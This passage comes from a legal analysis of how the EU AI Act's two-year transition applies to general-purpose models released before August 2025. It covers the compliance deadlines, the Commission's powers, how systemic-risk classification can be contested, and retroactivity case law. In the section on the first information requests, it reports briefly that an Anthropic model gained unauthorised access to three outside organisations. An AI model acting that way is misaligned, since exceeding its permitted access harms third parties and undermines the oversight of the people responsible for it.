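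Reducing risk is much harder. A filter on Meta's servers doesn't affect copies on other people's computers, and users can often remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests by fine-tuning it. Samwald and colleagues require safeguards that suit how the provider distributes the model and are sufficiently robust against such attacks. If a model's parameters have been public since 2024, the provider may be unable to add any safeguard now that meets that standard.

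If the risks are unacceptable, the Code's remedies include withdrawing or recalling the model. The provider can stop offering downloads, but it cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. The Court of Justice recognises the principle that nobody is obliged to do the impossible, so a provider should not be in breach merely because old copies remain. It still has to do what it can, such as releasing a safer version, warning firms that use the old one, and offering them tools to filter its output.

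The provider also has to keep watching for misuse, although it cannot see how people use their copies of the model. The Code suggests monitoring software repositories, known malware and public forums. But the Code's security commitment ends once the parameters are publicly available, because they can no longer be stolen.

### Models withdrawn before the deadline

Some providers will retire their older models before August 2027. Article 111(3) may still apply to these models, because it covers models that "have been placed on the market" before August 2025 and does not require them to still be on the market two years later.

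The safety duties should end once nobody uses the model any more, because its use no longer creates a risk to evaluate or mitigate. The Commission describes a model's lifecycle as its development, market availability and use, and post-release monitoring under the Code ends when the provider retires the model. The provider should still delete the parameters securely or keep protecting them, since a thief could put a retired model back into use.

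It is less clear whether a provider that retires a model before the deadline must still publish a training summary. The wording and purpose of the duty favour publication. The Guidelines require a summary for "all the provider's models placed on the market", and the summary is partly meant to help copyright holders enforce their rights, including those whose works were used to train a model that has since been retired. The provider can argue that it had no model on the market when the duty fell due, and so has nothing to publish, and the AI Office might have little interest in pursuing the point. A provider that has the information would still be wise to publish it.

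A withdrawal also has to be complete. Closing a model to new customers is not enough if existing customers can still use it, and an open-weight model remains in use after its provider deletes the download page. Retiring one version is not enough either if the provider still sells another from the same pre-training run, because the Commission treats them as one model.

### A checklist for one model

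Suppose an American company released a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in the EU on 3 June 2024. The company sells access through an API, has not trained the model further and has no newer model. It has signed the Code and wants to meet the 2 August 2027 deadline.

| Date | What the company should do | Why then |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Collect proof of the EU release date. Document the compute estimate; with a 30% margin, it ranges from 2.1 to 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, all above the threshold. Stop deleting old training and testing records. | Planning |
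| January 2027 | Appoint an EU representative and start searching for information about the training data. | Planning; the representative is due by 2 August 2027 |
| 1 February 2027 | Notify the Commission through EU SEND, with any arguments against the classification. | Planning; due by 2 August 2027 on the best reading |
| 1 March 2027 | Adopt the Framework and give the AI Office access within five business days. Invite outside evaluators to apply. | The Code allows four weeks after notification; it suggests keeping a call for evaluators open for 20 business days |
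| April and May 2027 | Test the model with current methods. | The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations |
| June 2027 | Decide whether the risks are acceptable. If not, add safeguards and test again, or prepare to restrict or withdraw the model. | Leaves time for a second round |
| July 2027 | Finish the documentation, copyright policy and training summary, with reasons for any gaps. Rehearse incident reporting. | Planning |
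| 2 August 2027 | Have the documentation ready for the AI Office and supply customers with theirs. Publish the summary, submit the Model Report, and have incident reporting and security in place. | Article 111(3) |
| 2 August 2028 | Review the Framework. | The Code requires a review at least every 12 months, here counted from the deadline |
| 3 June 2034 | Keep the Code's technical documentation until at least this date. | Ten years after the EU release |

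## Can the Commission act on an existing model before August 2027?

Yes, the Commission has been able to ask for information about an existing model since 2 August 2026. It can probably also test the model and order measures against a serious systemic risk. But it cannot fine or otherwise punish the provider for not meeting duties that do not yet apply, such as providing a training summary, which the Act does not require until August 2027. No court has ruled on these limits, and the incidents the Commission is known to be investigating involve recent models.

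### What each power depends on

Article 111(3) gives providers more time to meet their obligations. It does not mention the Commission's powers, which are in a different chapter of the Act and have their own conditions.

| Power | When the Commission can use it | On an existing model now? |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | It needs the information to assess compliance, or the scientific panel needs it for its work | Probably |
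| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | The information it has is not enough to assess compliance, or it is investigating a systemic risk | Probably, to investigate a systemic risk |
| Require measures (Article 93) | The provider has to be brought into compliance, or an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk | Probably, against a systemic risk |
| Impose a fine (Article 101) | The provider breached a duty, disobeyed a required measure, withheld or falsified information, or refused access to the model | Not for duties due in August 2027; probably for obstruction |

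### Requests for information

The Commission can ask a provider about an existing model before August 2027, even if the provider argues that there is no compliance to assess yet. To determine whether the model qualifies for the later deadline, the Commission must be able to ask when it reached the EU market and which pre-training run it came from. It can also ask what steps the provider has taken towards compliance, since Article 111(3) requires those steps. It cannot insist on a finished document that the provider does not yet have to write.

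The provider has a better argument from the wording of Article 111(3), which covers "the obligations laid down in this Regulation". Answering a request is one of those obligations, so the provider might claim to have until August 2027 to answer. But "take the necessary steps in order to comply" fits permanent duties that need preparation, such as documentation, much better than answering a request that has its own deadline. In its Guidelines, the Commission also describes the transition period as an exception to the starting date for the duties in Chapter V, and the duty to answer requests is in Chapter IX.

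### Evaluations and required measures

The AI Office can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks even if it does not suspect a breach. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the AI Office can appoint independent experts and demand access through an API or to the source code. If the scientific panel warned in March 2027 that new software had made a 2024 model useful for cyberattacks, the AI Office could test that model. If the provider had published the parameters, as Meta did with Llama 3.1 405B, the AI Office could simply download them.

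This ground for an evaluation covers only systemic-risk models, so the Commission can use it for existing models now only if they can already be in that class. The better reading of the Act is that they can. The Commission can remove any doubt about a particular model by designating it as a systemic-risk model, and has had the power to do so since 2 August 2025, according to its Guidelines. Designation should not bring forward the deadline for an existing model's provider, because Article 111(3) makes no exception for designated models.

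If the tests confirmed the danger, the Commission could require the provider to reduce it. In extreme cases, the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier mentioned all three options on 11 September 2026 when a journalist asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Cornelißen reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

Article 55 requires providers to look for risks and reduce them on their own initiative, while Article 93 lets the Commission respond to a specific danger for which it has evidence. The provider could object that the Commission was demanding in March what Article 55 does not require until August. But if the transition period blocked Article 93 as well, the Commission would have to leave a dangerous model on sale merely because it was old. A court would still expect the measure to be proportionate, and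 a recall would be much harder to justify than a filter if the provider had broken no rule.

The Commission and the provider may also settle the matter by agreement. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requires any action, and the Commission can make commitments the provider offers there legally binding. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies offer remedies to end an investigation without a finding that they broke the law. For an ageing model, the easiest commitment may be to retire it a few months early.

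### Fines

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million.

The Guidelines confirm that providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A provider that has not yet documented its 2024 model is therefore not in breach, and the Commission has no grounds to fine it. One sentence in the Guidelines could be read as applying to these providers too. It says that from 2 August 2026 the Commission "will enforce with fines compliance with all obligations" by providers that are not fully compliant on that date, but the surrounding paragraphs concern models released after 2 August 2025. Whether the Commission could later penalise conduct from before the 2027 deadline is a question of retroactivity.

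Obstruction is different because the provider commits it now. Cornelißen notes that Article 101 also covers incomplete or misleading answers and refusal of access to a model. Sources disagree somewhat about when the Commission can fine a provider for not answering. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, writes that the Commission can fine a refusal "on its own". According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission sends a second request and can fine the company if it ignores that one too. Either way, a provider that believes a question about its old model is premature takes less risk by saying so in its reply than by ignoring the question or answering it inaccurately.

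### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Each was titled "Simple request for information". Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

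Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests to Euractiv two days later. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft, by people or by AI. The Commission also asked them how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. These companies had not published a training summary or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

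Virkkunen did not name the recipients. She said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them. In mid-September, Cornelißen reported that the Commission still had not said whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received a formal request.

OpenAI and Anthropic had each received an information request by 14 October, when Euronews reported Virkkunen's remarks at a summit in Dublin (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the requests concerned the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had voluntarily disclosed documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Legal experts disagreed about whether the Act covers the incidents.

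The Commission has since asked for more information on how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and what the companies changed in response, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the AI Office could open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January.

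It is not public whether any request concerned an existing model. The incidents involved recent models, so the planned cases are unlikely to show how far the Commission's powers extend to existing ones. The copyright requests are more likely to have covered existing models, because a company that has published no summaries may have both existing and newer models. It could answer that summaries for the existing ones are not due until August 2027.

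### Has the Commission published a list of systemic-risk models?

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the press release announcing the start of enforcement, links to the Guidelines, the Code of Practice and the template for training summaries, but not to a list. This suggests, but does not prove, that no list was public at the end of July, and the Commission may have published one since.

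A list would be a poor guide to existing models before August 2027. On the best reading, their providers do not have to notify the Commission until then, and a model above the threshold belongs to the systemic-risk class whether or not it is listed. The list would also depend heavily on what providers report about themselves. According to Uuk, three AI policy organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) have asked the EU in an open letter to build the capacity to check such claims, including those about compute.

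### The year without enforcement and the transition period

People use "grace period" for two different periods that began on 2 August 2025. During the first, which lasted one year, providers of new models already had duties, but the Commission could not enforce them. *EU AI Act’s staggered timeframe might be more fiction than reality* (Bertuzzi, 2025) therefore called the rules "toothless" until August 2026. The second, the transition period for existing models, postpones the duties themselves until August 2027.

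| | Year without enforcement | Transition period |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 2 August 2025 to 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2025 to 2 August 2027 |
| Models | New models | Existing models |
| Did the provider's duties apply? | Yes | Not until the deadline, apart from taking steps towards compliance |
| Example: no training summary in March 2026 | A breach, but the Commission could not yet fine it | No breach |

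Only the first grace period has ended, although Stan wrote in the headline of an article of 3 August 2026 that "the grace period is over", and Mätzler uses a similar heading. A provider of a 2024 model that relied on these headlines might think it was already in breach. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A company that released a new model in October 2025 and planned to comply by August 2027 has been in breach since the release, and the Commission can now act on it.

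### Is two years too long or too short?

Those who want faster action have mostly argued about how soon the Commission should use its powers, rather than about the two-year period. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigned for early enforcement, said the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years" (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, complained of Europe's "silence" after the Hugging Face break-in. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the Act, also urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026).

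These arguments give only limited support to a shorter transition. Touzet wants regulators to focus on the few providers with the most capable models. The open letter that Uuk describes calls for full enforcement, including fines and removal from the market, but it attributes this year's increase in systemic risk to the latest models. If Touzet and the letter are right, models from 2023 and 2024 are not the most urgent problem.

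The argument that two years is too long is stronger for the ordinary duties. A software company that built its product on a 2024 model needs to know the model's limitations now, and a publisher may want to know whether its articles were in the training data. The provider already has much of this information on file, so waiting until 2027 helps the provider and harms others.

The European Commission acknowledges in its Guidelines that providers of existing models "may face various challenges" in meeting the 2027 deadline, and promises to support them. It also notes that outside evaluators are still few and may use inconsistent methods. The shortage could cause delays if many providers of older models leave their testing until the first half of 2027.

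Two years still seems long enough. The Act entered into force in August 2024, so providers will have had three years to search for old records by the deadline. The Commission also does not require them to produce what they cannot reasonably recover. The lifecycle rule is harder to defend than the two-year period, because it gives the same extra time to versions that providers trained after they knew the rules.

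### Does the AI Office have enough staff?

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026. The regulation and compliance team had 34 people and the AI safety team had 38. According to Touzet, about 35 people worked on enforcement. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

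Even if all the new posts went to the compliance and safety teams, those two teams would have 110 people in total. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. The AI Office now also supervises AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and those integrated into the largest online platforms and search engines. The scientific panel's 60 independent experts can help, but they do not replace permanent staff.

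The AI Office has few staff and is preparing cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is unlikely to spend much time on a 2024 model before the August 2027 deadline unless something goes wrong with it. Its workload will rise sharply that month, when notifications and risk reports for many of the 32 models on Epoch AI's list could arrive within a few weeks of each other.

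## Can an existing model cease to count as a systemic-risk model?

Yes, but only if its provider persuades the Commission that the model does not belong in that class, or if the Commission raises the threshold. A model does not leave the class automatically when newer models overtake it. By August 2027, most existing models will probably be far enough behind the newest ones for their providers to make a serious case for removing them.

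### How far behind are the older models?

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced models. In its Guidelines, the European Commission expects the required level to change as capabilities increase, and it compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. If a provider notifies a 2023 model in 2027, the Commission would therefore compare it with the most advanced models of 2027.

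*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score. The best models' scores rose by about 0.55 points a year, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 2.65. At that pace, the best score would be about 3.75 in August 2027. The table shows how far behind some existing models would then be.

| Model | Score | Points behind the projected best score in August 2027 |
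|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 2.15 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.67 | 2.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | 1.98 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 1.66 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 1.49 |
| o3 | 2.51 | 1.24 |

GPT-4 was 1.05 points behind GPT-5. By Ho and colleagues' conversion, a gap of that size means the stronger model can complete tasks that take people almost 50 times as long. In August 2027, even o3 would be more than 1.05 points behind the best models. The ten best models of late 2025 were within about 0.2 points of each other, so none of the models in the table would be close to the leading group.

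The projection is rough. Progress seems to have almost doubled in speed in spring 2024, so the gaps may turn out to be larger. A model that is far behind on a single overall score might also still be good at finding software vulnerabilities, and the Commission could reasonably look at that skill separately.

The lifecycle rule can also weaken a provider's case that its model no longer counts as a systemic-risk model. If GPT-4o and o3 share a pre-training run, the Commission treats them as one model, and OpenAI would struggle to rely on GPT-4o's score while o3 was still on sale. A provider that builds a new version in 2026 on an old pre-training run keeps the later deadline but has a harder time arguing that the model is out of date.

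### How does a provider contest the classification?

Article 52(2) allows a provider to argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics, even though it meets the threshold. The European Commission describes the procedure as follows:

1. The provider notifies the Commission of the model and its estimated compute, and submits its arguments at the same time.
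2. The Commission examines whether the arguments are well substantiated and "manifestly" call the presumption into question.
3. If it intends to reject them, it sends the provider a draft decision. The provider can respond and has a right to see the file.
4. The Commission issues a decision with reasons.

The burden of proof is on the provider. The Commission does not have to show that a 2023 model is still among the most advanced, and if the evidence is inconclusive, the model remains classified as a systemic-risk model.

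The main evidence is the model's benchmark results. The Commission also strongly advises providers to include other information relevant to capabilities, such as the model's architecture, size, training methods, expected use of tools, and context length (how much text it can process at once). The provider of an existing model can test it directly, while the provider of a model still in training may have to rely on forecasts. Scores from the original release are not enough, because the newest models are tested on harder benchmarks and with better tools. A convincing submission would test the old model on the same benchmarks with the same tools.

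The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. On this factor, Mistral Large, at an estimated 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, has a stronger case for losing systemic-risk status than Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26.

The Commission's Guidelines allow a provider to succeed by showing that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. They explain that, under Article 3(65), systemic risks are specific to such capabilities, so a model without them cannot present systemic risks in the Act's sense. The Commission could object that being overtaken is not exceptional, since it happens to every model, and that age is not a "specific characteristic". But it would have to depart from its published reasoning to reject a well-documented case for GPT-4.

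A provider can also argue that its model presents no systemic risks despite having high-impact capabilities, but it cannot base this argument on safety measures. If a company adds a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons, the Commission considers that the underlying model still poses the risk and that the filter only helps the company meet its duty to reduce it. Otherwise, the filter could take the model out of the systemic-risk class, and the company would then have no duty under Article 55 to keep the filter running.

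The provider's duties continue until the Commission accepts its arguments. If a provider notifies in February 2027 and the Commission accepts its arguments in June, the special duties never fall due. If the provider notifies in July and the Commission accepts in November, it has to comply for about three months.

After an acceptance, the provider has to notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially, for example because it has trained the model further, or if it learns that its information was substantially wrong or incomplete. The Commission can then reverse its decision. In any case, the provider keeps its ordinary duties under Article 53, although a model with a qualifying open-source licence regains its exemptions.

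### Can a provider raise the argument years after release?

An existing model can cease to count as a systemic-risk model if its provider has not yet notified the Commission. The provider must submit its arguments that the model poses no systemic risk with the notification, which for an existing model is due by 2 August 2027 on the best reading of the Act. The provider of a 2023 model can therefore make its case four years after release, when the model looks much weaker than it did at first.

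Waiting until the last day would strengthen the argument only slightly. If the best models improve by 0.55 points a year, they would gain less than 0.3 points between February and August 2027. GPT-4 would already be almost 1.9 points behind them in February.

A provider that has already notified the Commission is in a weaker position. Suppose a company gave notice of its model in August 2025, when the model was among the best in the world, and submitted no arguments against classifying it as a systemic-risk model. By 2027 the model is far behind, but the Act has no procedure for submitting such arguments later. The right to reassessment in Article 52(5) covers only models that the Commission has designated.

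A provider whose model entered the class through its compute can still argue for a later review. Article 51(1)(a) covers a model that "has" high-impact capabilities, in the present tense, and a moving standard makes little sense if the Commission applies it only once. It would also be strange if providers could ask for regular reviews of designated models but never of models that entered through compute. If the Commission has already rejected a provider's arguments, the provider can also rely on the general principle of EU law that substantial new facts may justify re-examining a final decision. The Commission can probably consider a late request, but the Act does not expressly require it to. Providers of existing models should therefore include their arguments in the first notification.

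### Does compute still indicate capability?

Training compute is a reasonable guide to the relative capabilities of models trained at the same time with similar methods, but a poor one for models trained years apart. Ho and colleagues modelled capability as rising steadily with the logarithm of training compute within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models. Over time, however, developers learn to get the same capabilities from much less compute.

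Their estimate of this gain combines two figures. Multiplying a model's training compute by e (about 2.7) raised its score by 0.168 points on average. Better methods raised scores by 0.297 points a year with no additional compute. A year of better methods therefore raised scores as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

At a sixfold gain each year, the compute needed to match a given model falls by a factor of 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 over three years. A developer in 2026 would therefore need about 5 × 10^22 FLOP to match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in 2023. That is about half the 10^23 FLOP that the Commission uses as a rule of thumb for whether a model is general-purpose.

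The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The central estimate is fourfold a year based on Llama 2 and twentyfold based on Llama 3.1, and the full range is from no gain to fiftyfold. At fourfold, the 2026 equivalent of 10^25 FLOP would be 1.6 × 10^23, and at twentyfold it would be 1.3 × 10^21. The calculation also assumes that small and large models benefit equally. A provider contesting its classification does not need to resolve this uncertainty, because the capability scores in the table come from benchmarks alone.

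Reinforcement learning weakens the link further. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 were almost equally good at predicting text after pre-training but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than o3 in pre-training, yet scored 137 to o3's 149. The Act's count includes reinforcement learning, so it captures some of this effect, but it gives every operation the same weight, however much capability that operation adds.

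Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set performance records. This total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Some of the best models of 2026 therefore used less compute than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, a model from February 2025.

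### What would a higher threshold change?

Under Article 51(3), the Commission can adopt delegated acts to change the threshold or add benchmarks and indicators. The Act sets no timetable or formula for this. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. To be reasonably sure that a new threshold applies by 2 August 2027, the Commission would have to adopt it by the end of January 2027, or by the end of April if neither institution asks for more time.

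As of early December 2026, no draft or adopted act to change the threshold appears to be public, although Hacker and colleagues say the threshold is already under scrutiny for revision. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise it to 10^26 FLOP and review it periodically.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would release most existing models from the presumption. Epoch AI gives compute figures for 24 of the 32 models on its list, and 22 of those are below 10^26, including GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus. The other two, Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), would remain above it. The eight models without figures include o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

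Some of these results could change with better data:

- Claude Opus 4 may be below 10^26. Its figure comes from a comparison with related models, and Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says outsiders have generally overestimated the compute behind Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).
- GPT-4.5 may be above it. Its estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 comes from benchmark scores, and with that method's average error of a factor of 2.2, the true figure could be 1.4 × 10^26.
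- Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a safer case, because Anthropic itself has said that it would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model, according to a note published by Willison (2025).

A model no longer covered by the presumption could still count as a systemic-risk model if it actually had high-impact capabilities, but the Commission would have to show this without relying on the presumption. In practice, GPT-4 would then cease to count as a systemic-risk model.

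However, a higher threshold would also exclude new models. Most Claude models from 2026 would no longer meet it, although some are among the most capable in the world. McCandlish similarly argues that, in American rules, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP alone misses capable models. Anthropic called that figure a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, but since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower figure to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

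The Commission therefore has good reason not to raise the threshold just to exclude older models. The threshold is the same for models from 2023 and 2026, so an increase large enough to exclude the older ones would also exclude many of the newer ones. A benchmark that compares models with the current frontier would separate them much better, and Article 51(3) allows the Commission to add one. Until it does, it can use the rebuttal procedure to remove old models from the category one at a time while keeping new ones covered.

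### Can the Commission put a model back in the class?

The Commission can designate a model as a systemic-risk model even if it previously accepted the provider's arguments against classifying it this way. It can also designate an existing model that was never above the threshold. Under Article 51(1)(b), the model needs capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those of a model with high-impact capabilities. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's size, training data, compute, types of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, tools and users.

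Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, want the Commission to designate ESM3, a family of protein-design models from 2024, as a systemic-risk model. They give its training compute as about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold. In their assessment, ESM3 could ease four of the seven steps towards a biological attack, including designing and building the pathogen. They acknowledge that these ratings are subjective and that other researchers doubt such tools add much to the real-world risk. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output, which supports their view that the legislator had such models in mind.

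However, the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and its rule of thumb is that these must be able to generate language, images or video. ESM3 generates proteins, and Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate it at present. They propose that the Commission interpret "general-purpose" more broadly and revise its Guidelines. This obstacle would not arise for an old language model, which is clearly general-purpose.

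A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation six months after the decision, if it has objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since then. If the Commission designated a model on 1 March 2027, the provider could apply from 1 September 2027. If the Commission upheld the designation on 1 December 2027, the provider could apply again from 1 June 2028. If newer models have left the designated one further behind, that should count as a new reason, at least if the Commission based its decision on capabilities.

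The European Commission does not apply the six-month reassessment to models that it designates because their providers failed to notify it. A provider that believes its old model no longer counts as a systemic-risk model should therefore notify the Commission and argue its case, rather than decide for itself that it doesn't need to notify.

### Can an outdated model still pose a systemic risk?

An outdated model can still do widespread harm if enough people and companies depend on it. Hacker and colleagues describe a biased language model that many firms use for hiring, lending and content moderation, so the same errors would appear in all these areas at once. The harm would depend on how many firms used the model, not on whether a competitor had since released a better one. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly places special duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly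 users in the EU.

The AI Act gives reach a smaller role because it ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues criticise this restriction, since less advanced models can also discriminate or mislead people on a large scale. The restriction still applies, so a provider contesting its classification does not have to prove that few people use its model.

The Commission's better option for a popular old model is to designate it as a systemic-risk model. Annex XIII presumes that a model has a high impact on the internal market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, which a widely used API could easily reach. The provider would reply that a model without high-impact capabilities cannot pose a systemic risk as the Act defines it, however many customers it has. The Commission could answer that the words "or an impact" in Article 51(1)(b)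 would then have no effect. Both arguments are reasonable, and a designation based on reach alone would probably end up in court.

Designating an old model because it has many users might also achieve little. Article 55 is well suited to finding dangerous capabilities, but firms that depend on an old model mainly need to know its weaknesses, and Article 53 already entitles them to much of that information. Designation makes more sense if the model also has a specific dangerous ability. If the Commission did rely on user numbers, the provider could cite a fall in them when it asked for a reassessment.

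## Is the rule retroactive, and would it survive a court challenge?

The rule is probably not retroactive in the sense that EU law forbids, and it would probably survive a challenge. It uses past training to decide which models are covered, but providers have until August 2027 to comply, and the duties mostly concern models they still supply. The main limit is on penalties, since the Commission should be able to fine a provider only for conduct that took place once both the duty and the power to fine applied.

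No court has ruled on whether Article 111(3) is retroactive, and no pending case or academic study on the point appears to be public. The answer therefore depends on general principles of EU law.

### Finished acts and continuing situations

EU law in principle forbids a new law from changing the legal consequences of something that is already over, for example by taxing goods that a company imported last month. It normally allows a new law to govern the future of a situation that began earlier, such as an employment contract with two years left to run.

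In *Case 98/78 Racke v Hauptzollamt Mainz* (1979), the Court of Justice considered a retroactive regulation. Exchange rates were moving sharply in early 1973. The Commission used a border charge to offset these movements, and it extended the charge to wine from outside the Community. The regulation became available on 12 March but applied from 26 February. Racke, a German importer, had to pay the charge on Yugoslav wine it took out of its customs warehouse from 9 March, and wanted its money back.

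The Court said that legal certainty generally prevents an EU measure from taking effect before its publication. It allowed an exception if the measure's purpose demands it and the measure respects the legitimate expectations of those affected. Racke lost because both conditions were met. The charge had to follow currency movements at once to work properly. Importers knew that it might be extended to new goods, and the Commission had informed the trade in advance.

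In *Land Nordrhein-Westfalen v Pokrzeptowicz-Meyer* (2002), a Polish language assistant had a fixed-term contract in Germany when an agreement between the Community and Poland banned discrimination against Polish workers. The Court held that applying the ban to a contract that had not yet ended was not retroactive, because it affected only the contract's future. The Court applies a rule to situations from before it took effect only if the rule's wording, objectives or general scheme clearly require this.

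It can be hard to tell whether a situation is finished. In *Commission v Moravia Gas Storage* (2015), the Court described the protected cases as "legal situations that have arisen and become definitive under the old law".

The AI Act is not retroactive in the way the wine charge was. It was published in July 2024, more than three years before the deadline for existing models. A provider would therefore have to argue that its situation became definitive when it released the model.

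### The Rome landfill

The closest precedent is a dispute over Malagrotta, a landfill outside Rome. A 1996 contract between AMA, the city's waste company, and the landfill's operator assumed that the operator would look after the site for ten years after it closed. *Council Directive 1999/31/EC of 26 April 1999 on the landfill of waste* (1999) led to an increase in that period to at least 30 years. Arbitrators ordered AMA to pay the operator more than €76 million towards the extra cost. AMA objected that the directive should not apply to waste it had delivered earlier.

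The Court disagreed, according to *EU-Domstolens dom af 14. maj 2020, 2. afd., sag C-15/19* (2020), a Danish summary and translation of the judgment. The longer period applied to every landfill still operating on 16 July 2001 and covered the whole site, whenever the waste had arrived. Juliane Kokott, the Advocate General who advised the Court, argued in *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott delivered on 16 January 2020* that an operator can hardly look after only the new waste, because old and new waste mix in the ground and create the hazard together.

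An AI model's behaviour in 2027 depends on data from 2022 as well as on any later fine-tuning, and a provider cannot test only the part it trained after the Act.

The Court allowed the extra costs to fall on a customer that had already delivered its waste and paid the fee, and found no breach of legal certainty or of the ban on retroactive laws. Kokott had considered the customer's position finished at that point, so she thought a later surcharge would be retroactive. The ruling gives the Commission only limited support, because the Court relied on the principle that the polluter pays, and the AI Act has no equivalent principle for past training.

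The directive's transition also resembles the AI Act's. Existing landfills had eight years from July 2001 to comply or close, but did not have to meet the new location requirements, because operators could not move a landfill. The Commission's position that providers need not retrain existing models follows the same logic, but it appears only in the Guidelines, whereas the landfill exemption is in the directive itself.

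The Commission enforced the deadline, but slowly. It told Italy in 2012 that 102 existing landfills were in breach, and the Court ruled against Italy over 44 of them in March 2019, almost ten years after the deadline, as the Court's press release *Italy has failed to fulfil its obligations under the directive* (2019) reports. The Commission had to sue Italy because the Landfill Directive binds member states, whereas under the AI Act it can act against the provider directly.

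### Older chemicals and medical devices

EU product law has also applied new rules to goods already on sale. REACH, the chemicals regulation, required companies to register substances that had been on sale for decades and to supply safety data about them. The deadlines depended mainly on volume, and the last one was in 2018, eleven years after REACH entered into force. Requiring documents for a model from 2023 is similar, because the company has to produce new information about an old product to keep supplying it.

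Article 120 of the Medical Devices Regulation lets manufacturers keep selling many older devices for a limited time if they do not significantly change the design or intended purpose. But the rules on monitoring devices in use and reporting incidents have applied to these devices since May 2021. The AI Act could have made the same distinction, because a provider needs time to reconstruct its training data but could have started reporting serious incidents in 2025. Instead, Article 111(3) postpones both duties to 2027.

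These comparisons make it difficult to argue that existing products have a general right to stay under the old rules. They are less useful for judging whether two years is long enough, because landfill operators may have had to carry out expensive building work, while most of the AI Act's duties require documents, testing and safeguards.

### Is it retroactive to classify a model by its past compute?

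Article 51(2) classifies a model by the compute used to train it, which its provider can no longer change. This is probably lawful, because the classification determines who has to test models and manage their risks from August 2027, and does not make it a breach to have trained the model in 2022.

The Court of Justice accepted something similar in a case about A2A, an Italian energy company that had received unlawful state aid. Italy later introduced compound interest on the recovery of such aid and billed A2A after the new law took effect. The Court explained in its press release that a new law also applies to the future effects of situations that arose under the old one. A2A had received the aid before the new law, but its debt was not yet settled. Similarly, a model's past training matters if the provider still supplies the model.

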